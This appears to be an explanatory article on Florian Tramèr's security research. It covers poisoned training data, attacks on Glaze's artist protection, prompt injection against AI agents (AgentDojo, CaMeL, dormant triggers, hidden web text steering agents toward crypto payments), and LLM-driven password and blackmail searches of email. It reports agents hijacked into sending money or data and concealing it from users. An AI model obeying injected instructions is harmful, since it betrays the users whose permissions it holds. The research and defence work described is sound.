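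Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study and proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that the downloading program can reject any file that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The team also added the check as an option to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the second problem before the paper came out. The proposed remedies for it were to copy articles in random order or to hold each copy back while moderators review recent edits.

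Of the four cases, this one came closest to a real fix, but a strict hash check also discards good data. One dataset from 2018 contained 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original exactly. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. The warning also had little effect on people who had not received it personally. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

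### Glaze and flaws that nobody can patch

In 2024 Tramèr's group tested Glaze, a University of Chicago tool for artists worried about AI. Someone with a few of an artist's pictures can train an image generator to imitate the style. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. These changes are adversarial examples used for protection, and the attacker is the person who has to get around them to copy the style.

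Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They cleaned the protected pictures with widely available image software, trained a generator on them, and asked people to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected pictures. If protection made no difference, people would prefer the imitation from protected art half the time. With the best cleaning method, they preferred it more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool was used. Even without cleaning, they preferred it 30% of the time for Glaze, whereas the evaluation by Glaze's developers implied at most 10%. The group traced the gap to small differences in how they had trained the generator, which an artist cannot control.

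The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the group approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. The workers' lack of expertise is a limited weakness, since most of the buyers whom artists fear losing are not experts either. A score of 30% means that Glaze still made casual imitation worse on average.

The group notified Glaze's developers before publishing, and in a public reply the developers thanked them for the rigorous testing and responsible disclosure. The developers shared the script they had used for training but could not share the tool's own code, so the group tested the finished program from the outside. The developers first checked the attack with their own version of it. After the group sent them the original code, they acknowledged that it produced better images than their version. They still objected that removing the protection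 often destroys detail too, especially in faces and textured art.

The developers' main complaint concerns harm to users. They read the paper as an argument that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release a tool that might fail later. They answer that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, that artists are suffering harm now, and that artists understand they will have to update their protection. Hönig and colleagues actually make the narrower claim that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have withheld.

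Glaze also differs from a virus scanner in an important way, because updating a scanner protects the computer it already runs on, while updating Glaze cannot change pictures that people have already downloaded. Glaze 2.1, which the developers released in response to the attack, could help only with new pictures. The developers had warned on Glaze's website that the tool is not a permanent solution and that a future method might expose art it had protected. Whether the tool did more good than harm depends largely on how many artists posted more because they trusted it, and neither side offers a measurement.

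Delaying disclosure of a bug in ordinary software gives the developer time to protect existing users, but no delay could protect the Glaze-treated pictures already online. Meanwhile, more artists would post work in the belief that it was safe. That makes a good case for publishing quickly, although publication also teaches forgers what to do. The group replies that its best methods used only techniques available before the tools came out, so even unskilled forgers could have got around the tools from the start. This is plausible for forgers who like to experiment, but less so for those who would never have thought of the right combination.

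When a flaw has no patch, disclosure can still help people decide which risks to take. An artist can post fewer or smaller pictures, and Hönig and colleagues hope their results will lead to better non-technical protections. It is hard to tell how many artists heard the 2024 warning. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported that another team had found significant weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, but that total does not separate downloads before the warning from those after it.

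## What he expects of prompt injection as models become agents

Tramèr warned about AI agents before many people had used one. In late March 2023, OpenAI began letting people build ChatGPT into products that browse the web, and startups were already making assistants that could book flights or put meetings on a calendar. On April 3, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) quoted him as expecting products that let ChatGPT browse and act to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective".

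Prompt injection is more serious with agents because they act with their users' permissions, so instructions hidden in an email may get the recipient's assistant to send out private messages. Such attacks can be very easy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the magazine that he had put a line in white text on his web page asking Bing's chatbot to mention cows. GPT-4 later wrote in a biography of him that none of his awards were for his work with cows.

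In the same article, Tramèr also said he thought attackers would eventually poison training data, because adding chatbots to online search gives them a strong economic incentive. The article is less reliable on his team's experiments, wrongly describing the researchers as having planted images and Wikipedia edits themselves.

The titles of his later talks at IRISA and Stanford don't show whether his forecast changed. The Stanford keynote, "The Security Turing Test", on June 23, 2026, opened a session on trojans (hidden behavior planted in a model) at a new annual conference on real-world attacks and defenses. In the program from Stanford Security Lab, prompt injection had its own session that morning, and nine talks over the three days had it in their titles. Tramèr also chaired a session on AI on the web, which included a talk on injections that researchers had observed in the wild.

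His emphasis seems to have shifted more because the products changed than because his convictions did. He spoke about assistants within days of OpenAI's announcement, and his view of the underlying models has barely changed since his work on images. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), with Tramèr as corresponding author, still cites adversarial images, an open problem after more than a decade, to show how hard it is to make a model robust. The remedy has changed more clearly, at least in his joint papers. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that stopping stronger attacks would probably take breakthroughs in models' ability to tell instructions from data. By 2025 they were looking for ways to build a secure agent around a model that attackers can still fool.

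### AgentDojo

The 2024 paper introduced a test environment for hijacked agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, traced the weakness to the fact that a language model receives everything as text, with no formal way to separate the user's instructions from the material it reads. They simulated four settings: an office with email and calendar, the team chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

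40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases,

from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals.

They measured how many tasks an agent solves when nobody attacks, how often it solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. All three matter because an agent that refuses every request is secure but useless. An ordinary program, which an injection cannot hijack, checks the simulated accounts after each run.

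Models at the time solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. An injection disguised as an important message hijacked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, in about 48% of cases. The rate reached 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. The rate was zero when the attacker's goal combined two unrelated actions, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal details. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones also failed at the attacker's task.

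One simple defense cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5%. Before reading any outside text, the agent chooses the tools it will need and loses access to the rest, so an agent that is only summarizing email cannot send any. This does not help when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues also noted that an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a later task that supplies the right tools.

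The success rates are now out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it as the main test for 13 models from six providers.

### CaMeL and agents with restricted powers

CaMeL greatly extends the idea of deciding before reading. Tramèr co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which appeared at the SaTML conference in 2026. The software developer Willison (2025) explains the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who wants the document has tampered with the notes.

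1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. The notes cannot add a step, because the program exists before any model reads them.
2. A second model reads the notes and fills in the name and address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions cannot make it send or delete anything. They can still trick it into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
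3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address keeps its label, which shows that it came from the notes, through every later step.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, an unknown address from the notes fails the check, and the software blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

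In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. CaMeL adds the labels and the policy, which deal with the false address that his design would have let through.

An attacker can still corrupt the data used in permitted steps. The notes could name a different document, and the policy would not block this if Bob is allowed to read that document too. If an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in the calendar can change what the email says. Somebody must also write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is still not solved.

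*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which favors a rival design, reports a later test in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 138 of 141 cases in one category with one model. A fixed plan therefore isn't enough by itself, and the policies that make up for this can make the system much less useful.

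Two attacks counted as successes in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the assistant to follow a document's payment instructions, so obeying the document was the task. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defenses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, points out that the planner must know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes its program before seeing any output. The researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

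Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among several ways to restrict an agent. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models, so they ask what useful work a more limited agent can do safely. They describe six designs guided by the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

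| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | At most, trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
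| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, and another reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the second model extracts or drafts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program passes on |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before composing its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

How much an agent loses by planning ahead depends on its job. An email assistant loses little, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on the contents of an email. An assistant that organizes files may lose more, since its next command often depends on the result of the last one. Two of the paper's authors worked at Invariant Labs, but readers can judge the designs for themselves by checking which part of the system processes untrusted text and which part can take actions.

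### Evidence from 2026

A large public competition confirmed that prompt injection remains unsolved, though models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

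Even the lowest rate is about one success in 200 attempts, and someone sending emails could make that many. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas. But they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. The 17-fold gap between the best and worst models also suggests that developers can reduce the risk considerably without eliminating it.

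Agents that resist familiar attacks can still be vulnerable to others. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) tested nine commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google Assistant, 30 times each. Plain injected instructions succeeded at most 3% of the time, but instructions that stayed dormant until a chosen condition occurred succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, depending on the product. The dormant instructions resemble the waiting attack that Debenedetti and colleagues had foreseen, and their success supports Tramèr's case for adaptive attacks. In a separate test, a detector trained on dormant instructions cut their success rate from 34.3% to 3.0%, but the detector also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

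Attackers have started to use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in ten days, including Claude for Chrome. These reports support Tramèr's 2023 warning about this kind of attack. They are weaker evidence for "disaster", because hidden text on a website shows that someone attempted an attack, not that it caused a loss.

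*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), is more pessimistic than Tramèr's joint papers. They imagine an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim of approval contains no instruction for a filter to catch. The agent should act on the claim only if it is true, but an agent that has only the email cannot tell whether it is. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions.

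Their experiments demonstrate the problem in practice. An automated search for misleading context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed attacks. They also tested two detectors on pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant was authorized to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

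This is a serious objection to relying on detectors. If it holds, a system like CaMeL would mainly become less useful, since a strict policy could hold the refund until somebody confirmed it. An agent that could look up the approval in the department's own records would avoid the dilemma in this case, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call for better ways to verify context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues already accept that their secure agents cannot perform arbitrary tasks. The two groups disagree mostly about how much valuable work such agents can still do.

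### Cheaper attacks on ordinary people

Tramèr's other concern does not require a hijacked assistant, because here the attacker runs the language model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a paper he co-wrote, start from a simple account of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

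Criminals have usually had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and sending the same attack to millions of people. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, takes the second approach. Searching each computer for the secret its owner would pay most to hide might earn more, but the human labor would cost more than most victims would pay. A language model could do the searching instead. Its mistakes would matter less than in most jobs, since an attacker who fails with 10% of victims loses only about 10% of the income.

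The team tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100, and over 95% were correct. The team calculated that the extra expense would be worthwhile if a password was worth more than $0.40 and checking the results cost nothing.

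They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet go through each employee's mail and describe the people in it. From clues spread over many messages, it correctly inferred that one employee was having an affair with a coworker. A blackmailer could use such a secret, and a search for passwords or card numbers would not find it. But no other model they tried identified the affair reliably, and processing all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars.

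The experiment assumes that the attacker has already broken into the victim's computer, and a language model may or may not make that break-in easier. The emails are also more than twenty years old, from a time when people sent passwords by email more often. Because the emails are public, the model may have seen some of them in training, but it would not have seen a stranger's private mail. Carlini and colleagues admit that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and base their forecast on falling prices. GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at about a hundredth of the price.

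They applied the same reasoning to obscure software, which attackers used to ignore because it had too few users to be worth the effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The team confirmed 19 of them, three of high severity, and wrote to the developers. Only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Responsible disclosure depends on somebody reading the warning, and small projects often have nobody assigned to do that.
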